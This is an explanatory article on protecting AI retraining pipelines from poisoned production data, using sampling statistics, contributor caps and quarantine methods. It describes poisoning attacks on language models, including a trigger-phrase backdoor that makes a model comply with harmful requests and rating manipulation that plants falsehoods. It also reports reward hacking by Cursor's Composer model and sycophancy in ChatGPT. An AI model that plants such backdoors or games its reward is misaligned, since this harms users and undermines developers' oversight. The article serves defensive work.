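# Protecting retraining pipelines from poisoned data: controls on untrusted sources and sampling checks on production events

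## How production events become model weights

Many AI systems learn from records of their own use. A company releases a chatbot, a spam filter or a coding assistant, logs what people do with it, trains an updated model on the logs and releases that model. A pipeline that does this repeatedly is a retraining loop, and the logged records are production events, such as a prompt with its reply, a rating, a click, an accepted edit or a spam report. Retraining is useful because language and users change, so a model trained once on old data slowly gets worse. But anyone who can create production events can also have some influence on the next model's behavior, and for a public product that is more or less anyone with an account.

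Data poisoning means placing data in a training set to change what a model learns. To guard against it, developers can refuse data from untrusted sources, inspect a sample of events before training, cap the number of events each contributor can supply, filter out suspicious records, test the retrained model before release, or wait before training on new data. Nearly all of these measures slow retraining or discard useful data, so developers have to weigh these drawbacks against the protection each one gives.

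### Where the problem first appeared

Spam filters that learn from mail were an early example of the problem. Such a filter scores each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail, then combines the scores of the words in a new message. Spammers responded by padding their messages with innocuous words, and for a few years people argued over whether this "Bayesian poisoning" worked. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) described an experiment by Lowd and Meek in which padding with random words failed and even made the filter more accurate, but padding with words typical of legitimate mail got spam through.

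That argument was mostly about getting a message past a filter that was already trained. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) considered a worse possibility, that an attacker could change the filter itself. They called attacks that work through the training data "causative" and warned that a system which keeps learning may be easier to mis-train. Its behaviour is designed to change over time, so an attacker can help shape that change, and a gradual attack may be hard to notice.

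*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated an attack on SpamBayes, a popular spam filter. In its scenario, an organisation retrains the filter every week or so on all the mail it receives. The attacker can send mail but can't choose how it is labelled, so every attack message enters the training set correctly labelled as spam. Each message contains a whole English dictionary.

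A word's raw spam score is the share of spam containing it, divided by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate mail containing it. For example, suppose a word appears in 50 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 5 of 5,000 spam messages. Its score is 0.09, low enough to count as evidence of legitimate mail. Adding 101 dictionary messages to the spam raises the score to about 0.68, and the scores of thousands of other ordinary words rise in a similar way. In the experiments, 101 attack messages in a training set of about 10,000 made the filter misclassify so much legitimate mail that most users would gain nothing by using it.

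The 1% figure somewhat understates the size of the attack, because dictionary messages are very long. At 2% of messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail combined, so even a crude length check should detect them. A "focused" version of the attack needs no dictionary. To keep a competitor's bid out of someone's inbox, for example, the attacker sends spam full of words that the bid will probably contain. With 300 such messages against an inbox of 5,000, correctly guessing 30% of the words in each targeted email changed the classification of 60% of those emails.

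### Weights, fine-tuning and rewards

Like a table of word scores, a chatbot is made of numbers that training adjusts, but it has far more of them. These numbers, called weights, determine how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. Training on a production event makes many tiny adjustments to the weights rather than storing the event like a row in a database, so nobody can simply delete it afterwards.

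Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more selective dataset. Supervised fine-tuning uses prompts paired with good replies and raises the probability of those replies. Preference tuning uses judgments of replies to make highly rated ones more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual methods. Developers can train a separate reward model that gives every reply a score *r*, fitted so that the probability of people preferring reply A to reply B equals σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the chatbot's weights to raise the average score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.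 Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the weights from pairs of better and worse replies. A related method, KTO, works with a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one reply, which is the feedback chatbot users mostly give.

Reinforcement learning can also derive rewards directly from users' actions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives an example from Cursor, a code editor whose Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit. If the developers want a suggestion to appear only when it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance, they can assign a reward of 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one and 0 to showing nothing. When the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.25. No one labels the data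 by hand, because the user's keypress serves as the label, whatever the reason for it.

### One thumbs-up, from log to release

Suppose a user asks a chatbot a question, likes the reply and presses thumbs-up. *Lecture 6* (Tobin, Le and Rachakonda, 2022), part of a course on building machine-learning products, divides the steps that follow into logging, curation, a trigger for retraining, dataset formation, training, offline testing, and deployment with live testing.

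According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, when a user rates a response, the company may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training in general. Business customers' data is excluded by default. Both the user and the writer of any text the user pasted in can therefore influence what is logged. The available control at this stage is a rule about which accounts and sources may enter the log. Under the policy in Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, for example, feedback data excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copied it into the chat. Anthropic also detaches feedback from the user's ID before using it. This helps privacy but makes it harder to cap events per account, because they have to be counted before the ID is removed or tracked with a substitute for it. Provenance,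 the record of where a piece of data came from and how it has changed, also has to be captured at this stage because it can't be reliably reconstructed later.

Most logged events never reach training. The simplest method in Tobin and colleagues is to log everything and sample uniformly at random until the team has as much data as it can handle. This works poorly for ratings because they are so rare. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a Meta chatbot on heart-shaped "Love" reactions, which users gave to roughly 0.1% of messages. Loved replies made up 10% of the million examples used for the reward model. By those proportions, a loved reply was about 110 times as likely to be selected as any other reply, so an attacker could improve a poisoned reply's chances by reacting to it with a heart. SE-ML's *Automate Feedback Loops Between Production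 Monitoring and Training Pipelines*, a guide to engineering practice, recommends flagging low-confidence predictions, odd inputs and user corrections for review and possible retraining. These criteria find real failures, but an attacker can also create events that meet them. The guide also places automatic checks at this stage for duplicates, inconsistent labels and data unlike the current training set. Filters, contributor caps and human inspection fit here too, because the batch has been assembled but has not yet changed any weights.

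The pipeline then has to turn the event into a number, which is easy for a thumbs-up but harder when the user doesn't respond. Han and colleagues counted every reply without a heart as a 0. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, which documents software for Cursor-style training, a suggestion counts as rejected if the user has not pressed Tab within ten seconds, so a programmer who steps away from the keyboard is recorded as giving negative feedback. The engineers who write these rules, the users who supply the signals and any paid annotators who label doubtful cases all influence the result. A second labeller or a periodic audit of the conversion rules can serve as a check at this stage. At Meta, the conversion was known to penalise caution, because users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even a proper one. Filtering the data with a light safety classifier helped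 only marginally, and the team left adversarial examples in, relying on a separate safety reward during training.

Ordinary users can't access the training run directly, unlike the engineers and anyone who has broken into their systems or supplied the model they start from. The main control is a limit on the weight given to the user signal. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, then compared weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on the Love score. The penalty for drifting from the starting model also limits the signal's influence, but developers use it for stability, and it isn't guaranteed to stop an attacker.

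A retrained model must then pass the release gate, a set of tests and approvals, before it serves users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the gate for ChatGPT: offline test sets, hands-on sessions with experts, safety evaluations, and small A/B tests, in which a few users get the new model and the company compares the results. A/B tests also give users some influence over the release, because developers measure their approval. Meta's reward model raises a similar problem. Its average score closely tracked the rate of Love reactions in live tests, with a correlation of 0.95 over ten model versions, and Han and colleagues proposed using it to block bad releases, together with independent checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. The independent checks are essential because a reward model trained on poisoned ratings would tend to give high marks to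 a chatbot trained on the same ratings.

If the model passes, the new weights go out to everyone, the model's replies become new production events, and the loop repeats. This stage should include gradual rollout, monitoring and a quick way to restore the previous model. SE-ML also recommends versioning every batch of data and linking it to the training runs that used it. Otherwise, a rollback restores the old weights but leaves the bad events in the log, where the next run can pick them up.

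### How often the loop runs

Scheduled retraining is the simplest arrangement. In an example from Tobin and colleagues, a team trains once a week on the last month's data, so each event is eligible for about four successive runs. If reviewers miss a poisoned event before the first run, it can do harm in about three more, though they can also look for it again before each one. The schedule also gives people a known interval to inspect the batch.

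Drift-triggered retraining starts when a monitored measure moves too far, such as when incoming prompts stop resembling the training data. Threshold-based retraining starts once enough new labelled events have accumulated. Both avoid unnecessary runs, but they also give outsiders some control over the timing, since a flood of unusual traffic can trigger a run. Tobin and colleagues list an attack by a malicious user among the ordinary causes of temporary drift, so an automatic trigger could start a run that trains the model on the attacker's data.

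Continuous retraining removes most of the gap between collecting an event and training on it. Cursor has shipped new versions of its Composer coding model as often as every five hours. One technical reason for this speed is that this kind of reinforcement learning works best when the replies come from the same version of the model that is being trained. A waiting period, or deliberate delay before training on collected events, therefore does more harm to training here than in a weekly loop, because the model has changed by the time the data clears.

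### Two meanings of sampling

Engineers use "sampling" to mean both selecting events to train on and selecting events to inspect, which have very different effects. Suppose a log contains a million events, 500 of them poisoned. Training on a random tenth of the log lowers the number of poisoned events in the training set to about 50, but their share stays at 0.05%. Inspecting a random thousand events turns up 0.5 poisoned events on average. Inspection removes nothing by itself, so it helps only if reviewers act on the rest of the batch when they find a poisoned event.

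From here on, an inspection sample means a set of events drawn from a batch and examined before the batch may be used for training. If a team reweights its log before training, a sample from the log doesn't represent the data the model will be trained on. A thousand messages from Meta's raw traffic would contain about one Love reaction, while a thousand examples from the finished reward-model dataset would contain about a hundred.

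### Training data as untrusted input

Competent web developers assume that strangers will type hostile things into a form, and the same assumption applies to any data that outsiders can write and a retraining pipeline can learn from. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* tells developers to assume that both the data and its provider are compromised. A reviewer on the Shostack + Friends Blog was puzzled that the document presented this as a change of view, since tracking where untrusted data enters a system is ordinary security work. The reviewer has a point, but a hostile form entry usually does its damage where the program handles it, whereas a poisoned event affects every user of the model through its weights, long after anyone last looked at the event. The event may also be well formed, such as a genuine rating from a genuine account. InfoQ's *Understanding ML Model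 Poisoning* recommends keeping training data separate from production data, which conflicts with the purpose of a retraining loop, since the loop is built to train on production data.

The most obvious source of poisoned data is a malicious user. Microsoft gives the example of people submitting a legitimate antivirus program as malware so that a classifier learns to block it. Chatbot users seem to have less influence over training, and developers had some reason to feel safe, because one user's ratings are a small share of the total, preference tuning supposedly changes tone more than knowledge, and users cannot dictate the model's replies. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who controls only the prompt and the rating. The attacker gets around being unable to dictate replies by asking the model to flip a coin and state either a truth or a falsehood,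 then pressing thumbs-up whenever it states the falsehood.

A malicious publisher or supplier can poison a model without interacting with the product, because developers collect the poisoned data themselves from a website, a dataset or a contractor. The publisher may also be innocent. In another of Microsoft's examples, a company trains on market data from a trusted site and an intruder alters the site. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) separates data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure and hands over a finished model. Developers who receive such a model would not find the tampering by inspecting their own training data.

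Feedback from honest users can harm a model even without an attacker. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward for ChatGPT, among other changes, and the resulting model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause this and that user ratings had likely amplified it. At Meta, putting the heaviest weight on Love reactions raised the share of replies containing "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8%, apparently because people tend to send hearts at the end of a conversation. Contributor caps and fraud filters catch little in such cases because every event is sincere.

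Much of the log is the model's own output. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor's pipeline used to discard examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool. Because discarded examples carried no penalty, training came to favour invalid commands on tasks where failure was likely. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its training score in a way its designers did not intend. The developers fixed it by counting invalid commands as failures. Logged output can also carry the effects of other people's poisoned data into later training. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that when a model trains on text it has generated, corrupted samples can return in later rounds and be reinforced by the reward.

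The effects of poisoned data on a model vary as much as the data's sources. Some poisoning makes the model worse at everything, as the dictionary messages did to SpamBayes, and routine accuracy tests have a good chance of detecting it. Targeted poisoning changes the model's behaviour on one subject, such as a competitor's bid or a fact about one company, and leaves average accuracy nearly unchanged. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reported that the most common poisoning in practice was "model skewing", in which attackers shift the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable content in their favour.

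A backdoor is harder to find than either, because it is learned behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present. Sanderson and colleagues used the phrase "I need an honest answer, no games." as the cue. They altered about 90 (2%) of the 4,500 examples that taught a model to refuse harmful requests. After fine-tuning, the model complied with more than 90% of harmful requests containing the phrase but still refused those without it. Preference tuning on clean data then brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Flipping 5% of the preference pairs also had little effect when the fine-tuning data was clean and the model was trained with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Poisoning both datasets brought the backdoor back. A team that checks only whether each dataset would do harm alone can therefore approve two datasets that together create a backdoor.

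## Theory: what an inspection sample can catch

A reviewer can only catch a poisoned event that is in the sample, so the sample size limits what even a perfect reviewer can catch. Election auditors, nuclear inspectors and factories have the same problem, and all use versions of one short formula. The formula gives rather discouraging results for a small attack on a large batch.

### The detection formula

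Suppose a team inspects a random fraction *f* of a batch that contains *k* poisoned events. Each poisoned event has a chance 1 − *f* of staying out of the sample. The chance that all *k* stay out is about (1 − *f*)ᵏ, so

chance of seeing at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

When a team draws a fixed number of events, the formula very slightly underestimates the true chance because the team never draws the same event twice. When *f* is small, the result is close to 1 − e^(−*fk*), where *fk* is the average number of poisoned events in the sample.

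*On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest, 2006) addresses the same problem for elections, where someone may have tampered with a few precincts, keeping the number as small as possible. Under its "Rule of Three", a 95% chance of catching the fraud requires inspecting enough precincts to find three bad ones on average, because the chance of finding none is then about e⁻³, or 5%. For samples without repeats, Rivest estimates the number to inspect as *n*(1 − e^(−3/*b*)), where *n* is the number of objects and *b* is the number of bad ones.

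Suppose 250 events in a batch of 1,000,000 production events are poisoned. The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which describes backdoors planted with that many documents in models of very different sizes. An attack through ratings or edits might need many more events or far fewer. By Rivest's estimate, the team would need to inspect 11,928 events for a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned event. If it inspects 500, the chance is about 12%.

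The table assumes 250 poisoned events in each batch, a reviewer who never makes a mistake, and two minutes per event.

| Events inspected | Reviewer time | Chance in a batch of 1,000,000 | Chance in a batch of 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 17 hours | 12% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 100 hours | 53% | 7% |
| 12,000 | 400 hours | 95% | 26% |
| 120,000 | 4,000 hours | over 99.9% | 95% |

### What happens as traffic grows

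Whether a bigger batch requires a bigger sample depends on what the attacker needs. If an attack needs a fixed share of the data, the batch size hardly matters. Rivest compares this to looking for black grains in well-mixed sand, where a handful is enough whether the sand fills a cup or covers a beach. An attacker who needs 0.025% of the batch must place 250 events among a million or 2,500 among ten million. In both cases, a sample of 12,000 events has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

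If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned events, review effort has to grow in proportion to traffic to keep the same protection. A product with ten times the traffic needs ten times as many reviewer hours, while the attacker's work stays the same. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, writes that a few hundred files can easily evade detection because training data is so extensive and varied. The formula accounts for the size of the data but not its variety, which affects how well reviewers recognise a poisoned event once they are looking at it.

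If reviewers inspect a fixed percentage of events, the sample grows with traffic. A 1% sample has a 92% chance of including at least one of 250 poisoned events at any batch size, but only a 63% chance if the attacker needs just 100. Rivest calculates that a 1% rule reaches 95% only when there are at least 300 bad objects. The main difficulty is the time reviewing takes. If a pipeline collected a million events every five hours and retrained on them immediately, a check with a 95% chance of including a poisoned event would take 400 hours of reading, so 80 reviewers would have to work at once.

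Spreading poisoned events over several batches does not help the attacker much. If 250 arrive over ten batches and the team inspects the same fraction of each, the overall chance of seeing at least one is the same as if they had arrived together, although some may reach a model before the first sighting. Repeating the full attack in every batch raises the chance of exposure. If an attacker puts 250 poisoned events into every batch of a million and the team inspects 500 events per batch, the chance of seeing at least one is 12% for a single batch and 71% over ten.

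### Missed events and false alarms

Rivest assumes a test that always gives the right answer, such as a hand recount of paper ballots. Reviewers of production events have no test that reliable. If a reviewer recognises a poisoned event with probability *s*, the inspection catches each poisoned event with probability *fs*, and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *fs*)ᵏ.

Plant health inspectors call *s* the "efficacy of detection". IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), an international standard for checking shipments for pests, advises against assuming it is 100% and uses 80% as an illustration. At 80%, the 12,000 events in the example become about 15,000.

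Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, measured the error rates of human reviewers. They recruited 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies and gave each one 1,000 small labelled images, 10% of them poisoned. Three inspectors checked the set for each of 16 attacks. Inspectors missed about 8% of the poisoned images when the attack changed only the labels, such as by marking a cat as a dog, and about 11% when it changed both picture and label. When the attack left the label correct and altered the picture slightly, they missed more than 86%, close to the rate expected from random guessing.

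If *s* is 14%, the worked example needs about 85,000 inspected events. That number doesn't transfer directly to chat logs, because a sentence has no equivalent of an invisible change to a pixel. But reviewers can still miss poisoned text. For example, a reviewer who has never heard of a company will probably approve a thumbs-up on a false statement about it.

The formula also assumes that a reviewer's mistakes are independent. Suppose all 250 events follow one template, and there is a 20% chance that the reviewer doesn't know what is wrong with it. Seeing 30 of them is then no better than seeing one, so the chance of detection can't exceed 80%, however large the sample. A second reviewer with different knowledge would help more here than a larger sample.

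An attacker can also plant many subtle events instead of a few blatant ones. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans for this by calculating its chance of finding at least one defective item across a range of scenarios, from a few items with gross defects to a large number with small ones. For production events, the chance of detection depends almost entirely on the product of *k* and *s*. If reviewers recognise 90% of blatant events and 9% of subtle ones, a sample of 12,000 has roughly a 24% chance of catching at least one, whether the attacker plants 25 blatant events or 250 subtle ones.

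Inspectors also raise false alarms. The 12,000 inspected events contain about three poisoned ones. If reviewers wrongly flag 1% of clean events, an assumed and fairly optimistic rate, they raise about 120 false flags, and fewer than one flag in 40 is real. The inspectors in Zeng and colleagues' experiment wrongly flagged 9% of clean images, a rate that would produce about 1,100 false flags here.

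Counting flags doesn't solve this. Under the 1% assumption, the number of false flags would vary by about 11 either way between clean batches, so three extra would go unnoticed. A second reviewer has to examine each flag, with more time and better information than the first had. At 15 minutes each, 123 flags would take about 31 hours, a small addition to the 400 hours of first-round reading. At the 9% rate, the second round would take about 275 hours. The 95% figure holds only if the second reviewer also recognises the poisoned events, so *s* has to account for that reviewer's error rate too.

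### Human and automated reviewers

A program can read every event, which sets *f* to 1 and removes the sampling problem, but the other two problems remain. At a 1% false-alarm rate, screening the whole batch produces about 10,000 false flags, and the program may not recognise the poison.

Zeng and colleagues also tested five automated methods for picking out images that were probably clean. People did much better than these methods when the attack changed labels, but worse than most of them when it changed only the pictures. The automated results varied widely between attacks. Under a label-flipping attack, 93% of the images that one method chose from the affected class were clean, compared with 83% for random choice. Under a different attack, every image the same method chose was poisoned, while 90% of randomly chosen images would have been clean.

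All five methods were statistical tests on images. A language model that reads conversations works differently, so its error rates have to be measured separately. It could still be useful for choosing which events a person inspects. If a model flags 1% of clean events and half of the poisoned ones, the flagged pile holds about 10,000 clean events and 125 poisoned ones. A person who inspects 240 events from that pile has a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one, while a random sample of all events would have to be 50 times as large to give the same chance.

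This saving depends on the model flagging poisoned events more often than clean ones. If an attacker writes events that the model flags just as often as clean ones, inspecting 240 flagged events gives only a 6% chance of catching one, the same as inspecting 240 events at random. If the model flags them less often than clean ones, inspecting flagged events is worse than inspecting a random sample, so it makes sense to keep inspecting some unflagged events at random, partly to find out what the model misses. A reviewing model produced by the same retraining loop needs extra suspicion, as does a reward model trained on poisoned ratings.

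### Acceptance sampling

Factories use acceptance sampling to decide whether to accept a whole batch, which engineers call a lot, by testing a few items from it. The purpose is not to estimate the lot's quality. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, part of an engineering handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, the US military first applied the method to bullets in the Second World War. Testing a bullet used it up, so the military couldn't test them all, but shipping them untested risked failures in battle.

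A basic plan sets a sample size and an acceptance number, which is the most defects the sample can contain for the inspector to accept the batch. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* gives an example with a sample of 52 and an acceptance number of 3. Under that plan, the inspector accepts 99.8% of batches in which 1% of items are defective, 93% of those with 3% defective and 22% of those with 10% defective. The inspector may therefore reject a good batch (the "producer's risk"), which in a retraining loop means running an older model for longer, or accept a bad one (the "consumer's risk"), which means training on poisoned data.

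The NIST plan would almost never catch the example attack, because only 0.025% of those events are poisoned and a sample of 52 would rarely contain one, let alone four. Industrial plans can tolerate a few defects because one bad item usually harms only the person who gets it. Poisoned events do their harm in combination, and finding even one is evidence that somebody may have placed others. These are reasons to set the acceptance number to zero. Allowing one poisoned event in a sample of 12,000 would lower the chance of rejecting the batch from 95% to 80%, and getting back to 95% would require inspecting about 19,000 events.

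This count has to include only confirmed events, because with an acceptance number of zero and a 1% false-alarm rate, a team that counted every flag would reject almost every clean batch.

A clean sample doesn't prove that the whole batch is free of poison, and IPPC makes the same point about pests. If the team inspects 12,000 events perfectly and finds no poison, it can say with 95% confidence that the batch contains fewer than about 250 poisoned events. With a clean sample of 500, it can say only that the batch contains fewer than about 6,000.

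### Choosing where to look

Uniform random sampling gives every event the same chance of being inspected, which is wasteful if some are much more likely to be poisoned. In stratified sampling, a team divides the batch into groups and samples each one separately. The groups might be new and old accounts, ratings and edits, or data from different suppliers.

Suppose accounts less than a week old supplied 50,000 of the million events, including all 250 poisoned ones. Inspecting about 600 events from that group gives a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned event. But an attacker who learns that new accounts are inspected can register accounts and wait eight days, and inspecting 600 events from new accounts will then find none of the poisoned ones. So every group should get some inspection, even those that seem safe. If the pipeline reweights its log before training, the inspection sample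 should use the same weights.

In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to a customer's check that a cloud company fine-tuned a model honestly. The company records the training run in blocks, and the customer has a sample of them recomputed on secure hardware. For an attack that replaces 10% of the training examples, they calculate that checking 20% of all blocks at random gives a 36% chance of detection, while half as many checks, all on the blocks where data enters the model, give a 98% chance.

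Their customer already has a fingerprint of the correct dataset, so any replaced example fails to match and there are no false alarms. A retraining team has no correct version of a production event to compare it against, so it can use the same sampling arithmetic but can't assume a near-perfect test.

Their advice on timing does carry over. The company must commit to its records before the customer chooses which blocks to check, and it must not be able to predict that choice, or it would cheat on the other blocks. A retraining team can do much the same by freezing the batch, storing a fingerprint of it and only then drawing the sample with fresh random numbers. If the team always reads the first events of the day, or only those with low confidence scores, attackers can learn the pattern. Freezing the batch also protects against insiders, who might otherwise swap events after the inspection.

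Jin and colleagues argue that unpredictable checks deter cheating even when the odds of detection are moderate, because being caught once permanently destroys trust in the company. This argument is less convincing for a public chatbot, where someone with a throwaway account can open another, than for a cloud provider with a reputation and a contract to lose. Data suppliers and paid annotators fall in between.

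### Five accounts or 250

A team can also sample contributors instead of events. Suppose 1,000 accounts produced the batch, with 1,000 events each, and five of them each supplied 50 poisoned events. The same formula applies, with accounts in place of events. Inspecting 450 of the 1,000 accounts gives a 95% chance of including at least one of the five.

That replaces 12,000 event reviews with 450 account reviews, which saves time if judging an account is faster than judging about 27 events. It could well be faster if the reviewer sees a summary that shows, for instance, 50 ratings on the same unusual question. A reviewer who had to read events one at a time would need to read about 58 of a bad account's 1,000 events to have a 95% chance of finding one of the 50 poisoned ones. Over 450 accounts that comes to about 26,000 events, more than twice as many as a plain random sample requires.

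Now suppose the attacker spreads the poison over 250 of the accounts, with one event in each. A quarter of all accounts are then bad, and a random 11 include at least one of them about 96% of the time. But the bad accounts no longer stand out, so to find a poisoned event the reviewer has to read everything the 11 accounts produced. That is 11,000 events, roughly as many as random sampling needed. The advantage of reviewing accounts came entirely from the attacker's repetition. A contributor cap pushes attackers towards spreading their poison this way, so a team that introduces one should expect account reviews to catch less.

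Real accounts also differ greatly in size. Election auditors have the same problem with precincts, and Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes*, warn that methods designed for equal-sized precincts can waste effort or give less confidence than claimed. If a few accounts supply much of the training data, choosing accounts with equal probability will usually miss them. A reasonable starting point is to select each account with probability proportional to its share of the training data.

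### After a hit

In the worked example, each poisoned event in the sample represents about 83 in the batch. Deleting only the three that reviewers found would leave 247 in place, so the team should hold the batch out of training while it investigates. It should also check whether earlier batches contain events from the same source, and whether a model already in use was trained on any.

The team traces the contributor first because this takes little work and may expose many events at once. It can pull everything the account submitted, then look for accounts with the same payment details, network address or pattern of activity. This works only if the pipeline kept user IDs or a substitute for them. The contributor may be innocent, since a stolen account or a software fault can produce the same records. Rivest makes the same point about elections, where a mismatch is a reason to investigate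 but may not be fraud.

The next step is to quarantine similar events, including ones from unrelated accounts. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) shows how a couple of confirmed hits can help find others. The method needs a small set of images that experts have checked, some clean and some poisoned. A separately trained network converts every image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. Each unchecked image is then scored by the share of checked images that are poisoned, with the most similar images counting most. The method removes any image that scores at least 0.5.

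Given two confirmed poisoned images and 20 clean ones, SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in a set of 50,000, against three kinds of attack. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean, but it removed no more than 2% of the data in total, which many teams would accept. It wrongly removed about 200 images when the clean examples covered all ten image categories evenly, compared with 1,500 or more when they were selected at random. A retraining team could apply this by keeping verified clean events from every major language, topic and type of feedback.

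SAGE did less well on a second dataset with 200 categories, finding only about half of the poisoned images, though the attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%. Backdoor attacks were also harder to stop and still worked 13% to 46% of the time after cleaning. These experiments used images. An attacker who expects a similarity search can try to make the poisoned events unlike one another. Matching the experimental setup requires two hits, and in the worked example a sample of 12,000 yields two or more only 80% of the time.

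Factories traditionally respond to a rejected batch by inspecting every item in it. In NIST's example, with batches of 10,000 items and 3% defective, this raises the average from 52 inspections per batch to 753, because the few rejected batches are inspected in full. Inspecting a million production events at two minutes each would take about 33,000 hours. Most teams can realistically only remove the suspicious part, discard the whole batch, or train on an older batch and accept some staleness.

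Holding the batch after every confirmed hit also lets an attacker block model updates. Someone who submitted 250 obviously malicious events to each batch could trigger a hold 95% of the time. The team therefore needs a way to release the rest of a batch once it has isolated the affected contributors and anything similar, and a time limit for making that decision.

### Honest drift and broken logging

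Samples of 500 are poor at catching a small attack but very good at catching ordinary faults, which tend to affect far more events. If a software update records 5% of accepted suggestions as rejections, a random sample of 59 suggestions that users accepted has a 95% chance of including at least one error. For a fault that affects 1% of events, the Rule of Three gives a sample size of 300 for the same chance. Reviewers have to compare the log with what happened, perhaps by replaying the session, because a wrongly recorded rejection looks normal on its own.

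Random samples also reveal changes in the data that no attacker caused. Suppose the share of prompts in Portuguese rises from 5% to 10% over a month. Random samples of 500 would contain about 25 such prompts at the start and 50 at the end, a larger difference than chance would normally produce. The team may then need release tests in Portuguese and reviewers who read it. The IPPC likewise lists several reasons for sampling shipments besides finding known pests, including monitoring a trade route and noticing organisms whose risk nobody has assessed.

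Only the random part of the sample can support estimates like these. If reviewers read 500 events because a model flagged them, the error rate among them is a poor guide to the batch as a whole. A team with time for 1,000 reviews might reasonably spend half on suspicious groups and half on a uniform random sample, and record which events came from which. Without that record, the team could mistake a change in the flagging rules for a change in the users.

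## Theory: limiting what one contributor can change

Inspection works only if somebody recognises a poisoned event. A developer can also limit how far any one contributor can move the model, even if nobody notices an attack. Some of these limits come with mathematical proofs. But each account, website or supplier counts as a separate contributor, and one person can control many accounts.

### Contributor caps

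If an attack needs *k* poisoned events and each contributor may supply at most *c* per training run, the attacker needs *k*/*c* accounts, rounded up. The 250-event attack needs 125 accounts at a cap of 2 and 5 accounts at a cap of 50.

The protection depends on what those accounts cost. An index from the University of Cambridge tracks the price of the text-message verification that fake accounts need. In the year to July 2025, the average was $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia, but $4.93 in Japan, partly because SIM cards cost more there. At those prices, 125 verifications cost about $33 in the US and $616 in Japan. A company can make the accounts more expensive by training only on paying customers' events. At an assumed $20 a subscription, 125 accounts would cost $2,500, but the company would lose all feedback from free users.

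Privacy researchers call capping each user's records "contribution bounding". *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) treats it as an optimisation problem of keeping as many records as possible while linking no user to more than *b* of them. This is easy when every record belongs to one user, but harder when a record, such as an email thread, counts towards several users' caps. In *It's My Data Too* (2025), Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues found that a simple greedy method for such records was competitive with more elaborate ones in most settings.

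Chat logs have a similar problem. When a user pastes a web page into a conversation, both the user and the page's author contribute to the event. If 250 honest users each paste the same malicious page once, a per-account cap doesn't limit the page's author, because each account has contributed only one event. The team would need a second cap on events from each source of pasted text, which requires good provenance records.

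Low caps also discard a lot of data. If 1,000 accounts supply 1,000 events each, a cap of 2 leaves 2,000 events out of a million. Suppose 125 of those accounts belong to an attacker and submit only two poisoned events each. The cap removes none of the poisoned events but raises their share of the data from about 0.03% to 12.5%, which is worse than no cap if the attack depends on share rather than count. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating synthetic data privately, notes that keeping more than one record per user often helps because the dataset is larger and possibly more diverse.

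A cap that resets with every run may also be too loose if each run continues from the previous weights and the effects of poison accumulate. One account supplying two events per run would deliver 250 in 125 runs, which takes 26 days at five hours a run. Counting each account's events over several months would prevent this.

### Training on a random subset

A team can also train on a random 10% of the events it collects. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned events in the training data then has to submit 2,500 on average, or about 2,760 for a 95% chance of reaching 250. Sampling doesn't change the poisoned share of the data, so it helps only if the attack depends on the number of poisoned events. Souly and colleagues found that the number an attack needs stays nearly constant as the dataset grows, in fine-tuning as well as in initial training, so sampling should help against at least some backdoors.

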